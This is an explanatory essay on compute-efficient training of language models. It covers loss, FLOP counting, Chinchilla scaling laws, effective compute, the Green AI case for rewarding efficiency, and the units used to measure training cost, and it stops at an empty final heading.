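# Compute-efficient training: the case for matching results at smaller budgets, and how efficiency gains are measured

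## Training compute and what it means to get the same result for less

Compute-efficient training means training a machine-learning model to a given level of performance with less computation. Computer scientists often judge sorting algorithms by how many operations they need, since every correct algorithm produces the same sorted list. In machine learning, however, Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that researchers often present progress as a new record score and ignore how much computation it took. Some researchers argue that a method which matches an old score with less computation deserves as much credit as one that sets a new record. Evaluating that argument requires understanding how people measure performance and computation, and how the two are related. Much of the evidence comes from language models.

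### Pretraining and loss

A language model is a neural network, a very long arithmetic expression with adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run it through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. It does this for billions or trillions of tokens.

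The loss is the average penalty for bad predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 1/4 gives 1.39, a probability of 1/100 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The average of these numbers over a whole test text is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is perhaps easier to picture. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, so on average it is as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the loss in terms of storage. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits per token that a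 compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. A loss of 3 in natural logarithms is about 4.3 bits per token.

Loss is the usual measure because pretraining minimises it directly and it changes smoothly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate a model's performance, meaning a hard metric such as loss, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems. They write that performance improves continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly. A small improvement in method can therefore lower the loss well before the model answers any more exam questions correctly. Loss also still distinguishes between models once they answer nearly every question on a benchmark. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare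 their models with each other and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its own models, all measured on one fixed set of held-out text from its codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

Losses are comparable only when they are measured under matching conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changes the score. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and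 Han trained models on text collections from different years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because a fixed test text favours whichever collection resembles it, and they accepted noisier results. OpenAI's series may also have this problem, since a lab that puts more code into its training mix should expect a lower loss on held-out code.

Loss also doesn't measure the effects of training done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much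 of the gain came from reinforcement learning. So when a method reaches a fixed loss with less compute, the result is good evidence about pretraining but weaker evidence about finished products.

### Counting operations

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, which looks almost the same, is a speed.) The estimate in common use comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. Working out how to change the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the network, at about twice the cost. That makes 4 more. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute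 C is

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 7,440 seconds, a little over two hours. The same calculation for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about 42,000 times as much.

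The 6ND estimate leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. This rarely matters much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count ranged from 1% lower to 10% higher. The choice of which parameters to count in N matters more in small models. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues include it. In a model of 124 million parameters, that table can hold nearly a third of the total.

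### Scaling laws and the compute-optimal split

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, relating loss to training compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of these when the other two are not limiting performance. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Reducing the loss by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. Because small improvements in loss take so much additional compute, a new method that lowers the loss only slightly may save a lot of it.

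A pure power law would carry the loss towards zero, which cannot be right, since many different words can follow "I really like" and no model could know which one the writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 124 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.72 + 0.65, or 3.06. More compute can reduce only the 1.37 above E, so each equal reduction in loss takes more compute as the loss approaches E.

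The formula also shows that fixing C fixes only the product of N and D, so a developer can use the same budget to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The loss depends on that choice, and a run is compute-optimal if it divides the budget to reach the lowest loss. The two groups disagreed about the best division. For a tenfold increase in budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. In one of their three methods, they held the budget fixed, varied the model size and plotted the final loss, and each budget produced a U-shaped curve with a clear minimum. Their estimates work out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

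They then tested the rule at scale. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam-like questions, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. The formula accounts for this quite well. Gopher's penalty for limited text was 0.25 and its penalty for limited size only 0.05, so too much of its compute had gone to size and too little to text. The predicted loss is 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and because it covers only two large runs.

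Later work has found more problems with the formula than with the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found that the published constants were off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, which if anything strengthens the case for growing model and data together. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts loss poorly for runs larger than those used to fit it, and that the predictions get worse as the runs get larger. The losses calculated here are therefore best taken as illustrations.

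By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 7.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is to train a model of about 250 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. The model of 124 million parameters is about half that size, yet the published formula gives losses for the two runs that differ by only about 0.01. Loss changes little near the best model size, so a developer who wants a small model for other reasons can train one with only a slight increase in loss.

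### What an efficiency gain looks like

If someone trains models with a single method at many budgets and plots performance against training compute, the curve rises. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that a better method shifts this curve to the left. The improvement might be a new way of representing each word's position in a sentence, or a cleaner set of training text. The old result then takes less compute, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect because more people can afford a given level of performance. They use the term performance effect for the better result that the old budget now produces. The same shift produces both effects, and each developer can decide whether to take the gain as a saving, a better model or some of each.

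A new method's compute multiplier is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. Effective compute is the actual training compute times this number. If a new method needs only a third of the compute, a run of 10²¹ FLOP does as well as the old method would have done with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is the run's effective compute. Trends can be described the same way. If each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed result, effective compute doubles every 12 months, to use the phrasing of Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Most writers call such a trend algorithmic progress. "Software progress" may be the better name, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also tracks gains from better data.

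Unlike a count of operations, effective compute depends on what it is measured against. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that any definition has to choose a performance metric, and gives the example "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". The number may change with the metric, the old method or the budget. Ho warns that the simple picture assumes parallel curves, and that the saving grows with the size of the run if the new curve is steeper than the old one.

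### Other kinds of efficiency

Data efficiency means reaching a result with fewer examples. It is easy to confuse with compute efficiency because D appears in the formula for C, but using fewer tokens saves compute only if the compute per token does not rise enough to cancel the saving. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens than small ones, but each token takes more compute. Hernandez and Brown separated the two effects for image classifiers that reached the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer passes and 5.5 times fewer operations per pass, so it used 25 times less compute. When text is scarce, data efficiency is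 useful even if it saves no compute, because extra passes over the same text bring sharply diminishing returns, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run a trained model. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size, needs about a quarter of the compute to run. This is the usual reason for wanting a small model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers who care about inference compute train small models on more tokens than the compute-optimal rule recommends. Patel and Han put the excess in leading models at up to 100 times. Such a run uses more training compute than its result requires, but it may save compute overall if enough people use the model.

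Hardware progress lowers the price of each operation but doesn't change how many operations a training method needs. Pilz and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of operations a dollar buys, which depends on chips, from the performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations per second that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. The two kinds of gain multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as many operations and a new method needs a third as many, the cost falls to a sixth. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but those prices don't show how much of the drop came from better methods. Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" for the two gains combined, while Hernandez and Brown count only operations. The narrower definition is the useful one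 for comparing training methods, because cheaper chips help the old method as much as the new one.

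## The argument for rewarding efficiency, premise by premise

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for rewarding efficiency. Its four authors wrote it at the Allen Institute for AI and circulated a first version in 2019. They use "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy through massive computation without regard to how much it uses, and "Green AI" for research that takes the amount of computation into account and tries to reduce it. They consider Red AI valuable and don't want to abolish it, but they object that it has crowded out Green AI.

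"Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences, ACL 2018 on language, NeurIPS 2018 on machine learning in general and CVPR 2019 on computer vision, and classified each paper's main claimed contribution as better accuracy, better efficiency, both or something else. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. If each conference supplied 20 papers, as the percentages suggest, that is two papers and four, too few for the difference to mean much. The evidence that most papers aimed at accuracy is stronger, since even CVPR's 15 out of 20 would make this likely for the conference as a whole.

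Schwartz and colleagues also broke down the cost of a published result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments the researchers ran. For a language model, E × D corresponds to the 6ND of a single training run, which leaves out H. If a team trains a model of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens 50 times to find the best settings, it uses 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A paper that describes only the final run accounts for 2% of that. H can be far larger than 50. Researchers at Google trained over 12,800 networks in one search for a better architecture.

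Schwartz and colleagues base their proposals on this breakdown. They ask researchers to report how many operations a result took, including those spent on tuning. They want a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model, which would give others a baseline to beat. They also ask for performance at several budgets, because the best method at a large budget may not be the best at a small one. They want conferences to tell reviewers that a paper can deserve acceptance for its efficiency even if it sets no record.

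Schwartz and colleagues don't number their premises, but the argument needs at least these four:

1. Conferences and leaderboards reward the best score, whatever it cost.
2. Rising costs shut out most researchers and make results hard to check.
3. If the field rewarded people for matching old results with less compute, they would find better methods.
4. Methods that researchers find on small budgets are useful to the whole field.

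### Does the field reward only the best score?

The survey of 60 papers recorded what authors aimed for, which is not quite the same as what the field rewards. Conferences had accepted all 60, so the sample can't show whether reviewers rejected efficiency papers or received very few.

If the field rewarded scores achieved by using more computation, the papers with the most hardware should receive most of the recognition. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Where a paper gave enough detail, they calculated the combined peak speed of its largest set of GPUs (the chips that most researchers train on). In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations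 and 20% to 33% of the awards. After controlling for year, venue and topic, ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher. So hardware seems to bring a little extra recognition, though peak speed is a rough measure of compute because it ignores how long the chips ran.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that releases its rejections. The rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Neither study shows that reviewers value efficiency, because a paper that used little compute may be cited for a useful dataset or a good analysis. But both suggest that the bias towards compute-heavy work is milder than the phrase "whatever it cost" implies.

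Companies that train large models already have reason to care about efficiency without encouragement from reviewers, since a compute multiplier of 2 lets each chip do the work of two. They also have reason to keep such methods from their rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. This is indirect evidence about efficiency, because the material may not have concerned training methods, but it shows that Anthropic considers research know-how worth hiding.

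Companies still publish many of their innovations, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations in leading open models to the papers that introduced them, and 29 of those papers came from industry.

The remaining complaint is about open research. Companies do work on efficiency, but outsiders can't check or build on methods that companies keep secret. Academic credit is one of the few incentives to publish such methods, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give away a lead worth millions of dollars. Rewarding efficiency at conferences would therefore mainly change what universities and the more open companies work on and how much they disclose.

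### Who can take part, and who can check?

Schwartz and colleagues reported that training XLNet, a 2019 language model, cost more than $60,000 at the time. They put the cost of reproducing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at $35 million. Few university groups could check such results by repeating the work.

It is less clear that cost shuts out most researchers, because many still publish using only a few GPUs. Among the 2025 papers for which Chen and colleagues had a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more. Even in research on foundation models, which are large models that other people adapt to their own purposes, Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. However, according to Chen and colleagues, the median peak speed of the hardware used in papers rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, mainly because researchers moved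 to newer chips and to machines with several chips.

Researchers may have adapted by choosing questions they have enough compute to study. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected dealt with pretraining, while nearly half studied inference. The pretraining papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest. These figures probably understate how many researchers are excluded, because they omit anyone who gave up for lack of hardware and never wrote a paper. On this evidence, the premise holds for large-scale pretraining but exaggerates the problem elsewhere.

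### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that rewarding efficiency would produce better methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build in their own knowledge of the subject. This helped in the short term, but general methods with more computation eventually did better. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if they had a fixed amount of it, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

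Sutton's argument extends easily to prizes for efficiency, though he was not writing about them. A contest at a small, fixed budget creates the conditions in which hand-built knowledge does best. If the field rewards the winners, researchers may spend years on tricks that cheaper chips soon make pointless. At the rate AI chips got cheaper between 2006 and 2021, waiting roughly two years would save as much money as a trick that halves the compute for a result. Budgets have grown as well, which shortens the wait. If the trick stops working at larger budgets, it will be of no use once budgets grow.

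The reply is that many efficiency gains build in no knowledge of the subject. Sutton recommends general methods that can learn the world's complexity without having it built in, and a better optimizer, or a better split between model size and data, is as general as the one it replaces. Cheaper chips don't cancel the advantage, because they help the old and new methods equally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaling law as a relationship that holds for a given architecture and algorithm, so a better method has its own curve. In Sutton's cases, the general methods were more efficient at large budgets, because hand-built systems could not match their results with the same compute.

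I think the reply succeeds, so the bitter lesson is a reason to be selective about which efficiency gains to reward. A gain that vanishes as budgets grow deserves little credit. Reporting results at several budgets, which Schwartz and colleagues already asked for, would help identify such gains, though it would still miss some that appear only at scale.

Whether rewards would produce more efficiency gains that last is a separate question. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test their ideas. A method that reduces the compute needed for each run has the same effect, which is one way rewards could help. The most direct evidence comes from speedruns, public contests to train a model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. These contests led to the Muon optimizer.

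Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, doubts that scale is as dependable as Sutton's admirers assume. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. According to the commentary *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found that this trend was systematic across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

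However, these comparisons use parameter counts, not training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens, and developers often train small models on extra text. Hooker's examples therefore show that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. They may reflect large savings in training compute, but they don't measure those savings. They also don't show that more compute has stopped helping, since a developer could apply the newer methods to a larger model.

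Hooker's argument about uncertainty is better supported. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) review a divided literature on predicting a large model's task performance from small models. Some researchers find clear trends, while others find abilities that appear suddenly or tasks on which larger models do worse. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts a product's abilities from its budget. These findings apply less to loss, which changes more smoothly.

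### What have small budgets produced?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how much compute it takes to develop a better method. The study covers pretraining innovations in two leading open models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model the researchers trained for the original paper. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of their chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100, a leading AI chip of the period, has a peak speed of about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

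| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | gives language models their basic design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW, 2017 | updates the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | spreads the memory load of training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
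| FlashAttention, 2022 | speeds up one step inside the model | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | divide compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | no estimate |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | no estimate |

By these estimates, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform that many in under 12 days. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design nearly all later language models use, took only about five times the compute of the 124-million-parameter run above. Universities contributed seven of the innovations, six of them with less than 10²¹ FLOP. So researchers with small budgets have found methods that developers of much larger models later used.

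However, research that uses few operations can't always be done in a small laboratory. Nine of the innovations took negligible FLOP to develop, and eight of those nine do the same mathematics faster or with fewer resources. Their inventors didn't need to train a model to completion, because the result would have been identical, but they often needed many chips for testing. One such project used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Many of these methods save time or memory without changing the number of operations, so they aren't strictly gains in compute efficiency.

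Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have blocked about half of the innovations. These figures probably overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

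Small budgets may matter less in the future. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used for each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the rise. All seven innovations that took more than 10²³ FLOP date from 2022 or later. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

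The list contains only successes, so it can't show how many promising small-budget ideas failed in larger models. It also omits most of the later work in which other teams confirmed that a method still helped at scale. Barnett didn't estimate how much each innovation saved, so the low-compute half of the list could account for most of the total gain or for rather little of it.

Low budgets also slow the search. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. One model Tadepalli uses, from Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to

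(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two groups have equal labour but one has a tenth of the other's compute, that group progresses at 10^−0.45, or about 35%, of the other's speed. The exponents are one modelling choice, and Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. That conclusion supports regulation to restrict research compute, and it seems to conflict with Barnett's. But Barnett asked which discoveries were possible on a small budget, while Tadepalli modelled how quickly discoveries arrive. Both could be right, because people with little compute can find valuable methods but will probably find them more slowly.

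### What conferences ask for, and what authors report

Some Green AI proposals are now routine, at least formally. NeurIPS asks every author of an experimental paper whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources for others to reproduce the work. The guidelines, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, call for the type of hardware, the compute for each run and an estimate of the total. Authors should also say whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because some of them failed. This disclosure covers H, the number of hyperparameter experiments, in the Green AI formula.

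Conferences have changed their instructions to reviewers too. ACL and EMNLP tell reviewers not to penalise a paper for using simpler methods, according to Hao and colleagues. The main language-processing conferences share a reviewing system that has a subject area for efficient and low-resource methods. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for highly novel ideas whose scope exceeds what a single paper can validate. This might help a researcher who can't afford a large test run, but the category requires unusual originality and isn't specifically for efficiency research.

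Papers don't report their compute consistently. Answering "no" to the NeurIPS compute question, with a reason, is not generally grounds for rejection. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answered "no" because the authors' local cluster didn't log its use, but added that a modern GPU could replicate the experiments in less than 24 hours.

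Two groups have counted how many papers report basic details of their hardware, and their results differ. Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of 6,517 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. That figure is probably too low, because they used a language model to extract the numbers. In a subset of 312 papers, the model found a GPU count in 116, while human readers found one in 172. If the model missed the same proportion everywhere, the true share would be about 24%. Some of the researchers may also have had no GPUs of their own to report because they used commercial models over the internet. Chen and colleagues, whose extraction method agreed more closely with human readers, found that the share of language-processing papers naming both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

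Reporting is improving, at least in language processing. Hao and colleagues also found that conferences which enforce disclosure tend to have higher reporting rates, though these conferences may differ in other ways. Code sharing improved faster. According to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them but didn't require it, and the proportion rose above 75%. Code sharing may have improved faster because authors can tidy up their code after finishing the work but can't recover compute records that nobody kept.

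The figures that authors do publish are often incomplete. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors and compared their answers with the published GPU counts for 140 papers. In 65 cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated, in 21 fewer, and in 54 the same number. Some respondents said they had left experiments out of the final paper, or had described only the cluster that ran the most experiments. Even an accurate GPU count isn't enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how much of their peak speed they achieved.

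## Units of cost: operations, time, energy and money

A published GPU count is hard to interpret because researchers can measure the cost of a training run in several units. These units are linked. Suppose a run needs C operations and uses n chips, each with a peak speed of P operations a second. If the run achieves a share u of that peak, then

time = C / (n × P × u)

Multiplying the training time by the number of chips gives chip-hours. Chip-hours times the power each chip draws gives energy, and energy times the emissions rate of the local electricity grid gives carbon. Chip-hours times the rental rate gives money. Each step makes the result depend on something besides the training method, such as the choice of chip, the skill of the programmers or the source of the electricity, so the ranking of two methods can change with the unit.

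### Parameters and operations

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, objected that researchers often report one or two measures of cost and assume that other measures would lead to the same conclusion. They considered parameter count the most misleading, though it was then the usual measure in language research. It helps show whether a model fits in a chip's memory, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the model needs. One of their examples is the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A version with patches 8 pixels wide has 86.5 million parameters, and one with patches 64 pixels wide has 95.3 million. Although the first version has fewer parameters, it processes 785 tokens per image instead of 17, so it needs 84 times as many operations and takes 65 times as long.

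Using the same parameters in several layers, as the Universal Transformer does, also lowers the parameter count without saving any computation. Dehghani and colleagues found that this model compared well with an ordinary Transformer at equal numbers of parameters but poorly at equal numbers of operations. Mixture-of-experts models have the opposite profile because they contain many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so the N in 6ND should be the number of parameters in use. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, describes a small language model in which extra lookup tables add about 150 million parameters but almost no operations.

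Operation counts are better for comparing training methods because they don't depend on the chip or the programmer, but they do depend on a counting convention. For the Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches, Dehghani and colleagues give 17.6 billion operations per image. Multiplying the model's 86.6 million parameters by the 197 tokens it processes gives 17.1 billion, so they evidently counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas 6ND counts them as two. Mixing the two conventions could produce a false twofold saving.

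An operation count also leaves out the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) adds that a total count doesn't distinguish operations that can run in parallel from those that must run in sequence. Dehghani and colleagues cite a case in which breaking a model's large tables of parameters into smaller factors removed 75% of the operations. The resulting model could still run more slowly on GPUs, which handle one large multiplication better than several small ones.

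The choice of cost unit can reverse a ranking of models. Dehghani and colleagues compared several families of image classifiers on ImageNet. EfficientNets were among the most accurate models for a given number of operations or parameters, but Swin Transformers were the most accurate for a given speed on a V100 GPU. EfficientNets were optimized for low operation counts, so it isn't surprising that they did well on that measure.

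These rankings concern trained models, and the problem may be smaller for training. Dehghani and colleagues also found that the measures mostly agree within a single family of models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Nearly all the reduction in time between 2024 and 2026 came from using fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the contest started from code that was already fast, so there was little left to gain from better programming.

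### Time and utilization

Wall-clock time includes the delays that an operation count misses, and it matters most to a researcher waiting for a result. But anyone can shorten a run by renting more chips. Chip-hours correct for the number of chips but not their type, so a team that switches to newer chips will report fewer chip-hours even if its method is the same. Reported time also depends on which parts of a run are counted. Karpathy's leaderboard for small language models, for example, excludes evaluation and logging. Counting training steps instead of time is worse, because some optimizers do more work in each step than others.

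Utilization, the u in the formula, is the number of operations per second that a run achieves, divided by the chips' peak speed. According to the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small language models, a run in January 2026 used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and took 3.04 hours on eight H100s. At their peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have performed 8.66 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time, so utilization was 50%. NVIDIA also quotes a peak of 1,979 trillion for the same chip, which assumes that half the model's parameters are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. Measured against that peak, the run's utilization was 25%, so a utilization figure is hard to interpret unless the author states which peak it uses.

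Utilization can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep improving at a steady rate for long. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes how utilization can still inflate estimates of progress. Suppose a company achieves 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Communication between the extra chips reduces utilization to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in method. If it also counts the full speed of the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same gain twice.

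Evidence from large runs fits this picture. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, one commenter listed published figures for large training runs and found that utilization had varied less than twofold over six years. The commenter said an AI model wrote most of the comment, but the essay's author accepted the point and revised the essay. Gundlach suggests much of the work on faster code makes larger models possible instead of making existing ones cheaper.

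### Energy, carbon and money

Energy use depends on how much power the chips draw and how long they run. Eight H100s, each rated at up to 700 watts, would use at most 17 kilowatt-hours in 3.04 hours, not counting the rest of the machine and the cooling. Many published figures are estimates of this kind. Rojahn and Grum, in a review of 103 studies, also called *Green AI*, argue that researchers should check such estimates against power meters.

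Carbon emissions also depend on location. A run that uses 17 kilowatt-hours produces 6.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 0.7 kilograms on one that emits 40 grams. A team could cut its reported emissions tenfold by moving an unchanged run to another country. Some companies also use market-based accounting, which credits them for clean electricity they have contracted to buy, whatever the mix on the local grid. Rojahn and Grum found that cloud companies' tools use different methods and often leave out water use and hardware manufacturing. The tools' figures are therefore hard to compare, and even harder to use for ranking training methods.

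The price of a run determines who can afford it, and prices allow comparisons between different types of chip. But prices change for reasons unrelated to AI research. At Karpathy's rate of $3 an hour for each H100, the January 2026 run cost $73. At the $3.44 that Gundlach used for 2024, it would have cost $84. A company that owns its chips has different costs. An author can also make a new method look cheaper by pricing the old run at an old rate and the new one at a discount.

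### The cost of matching GPT-2

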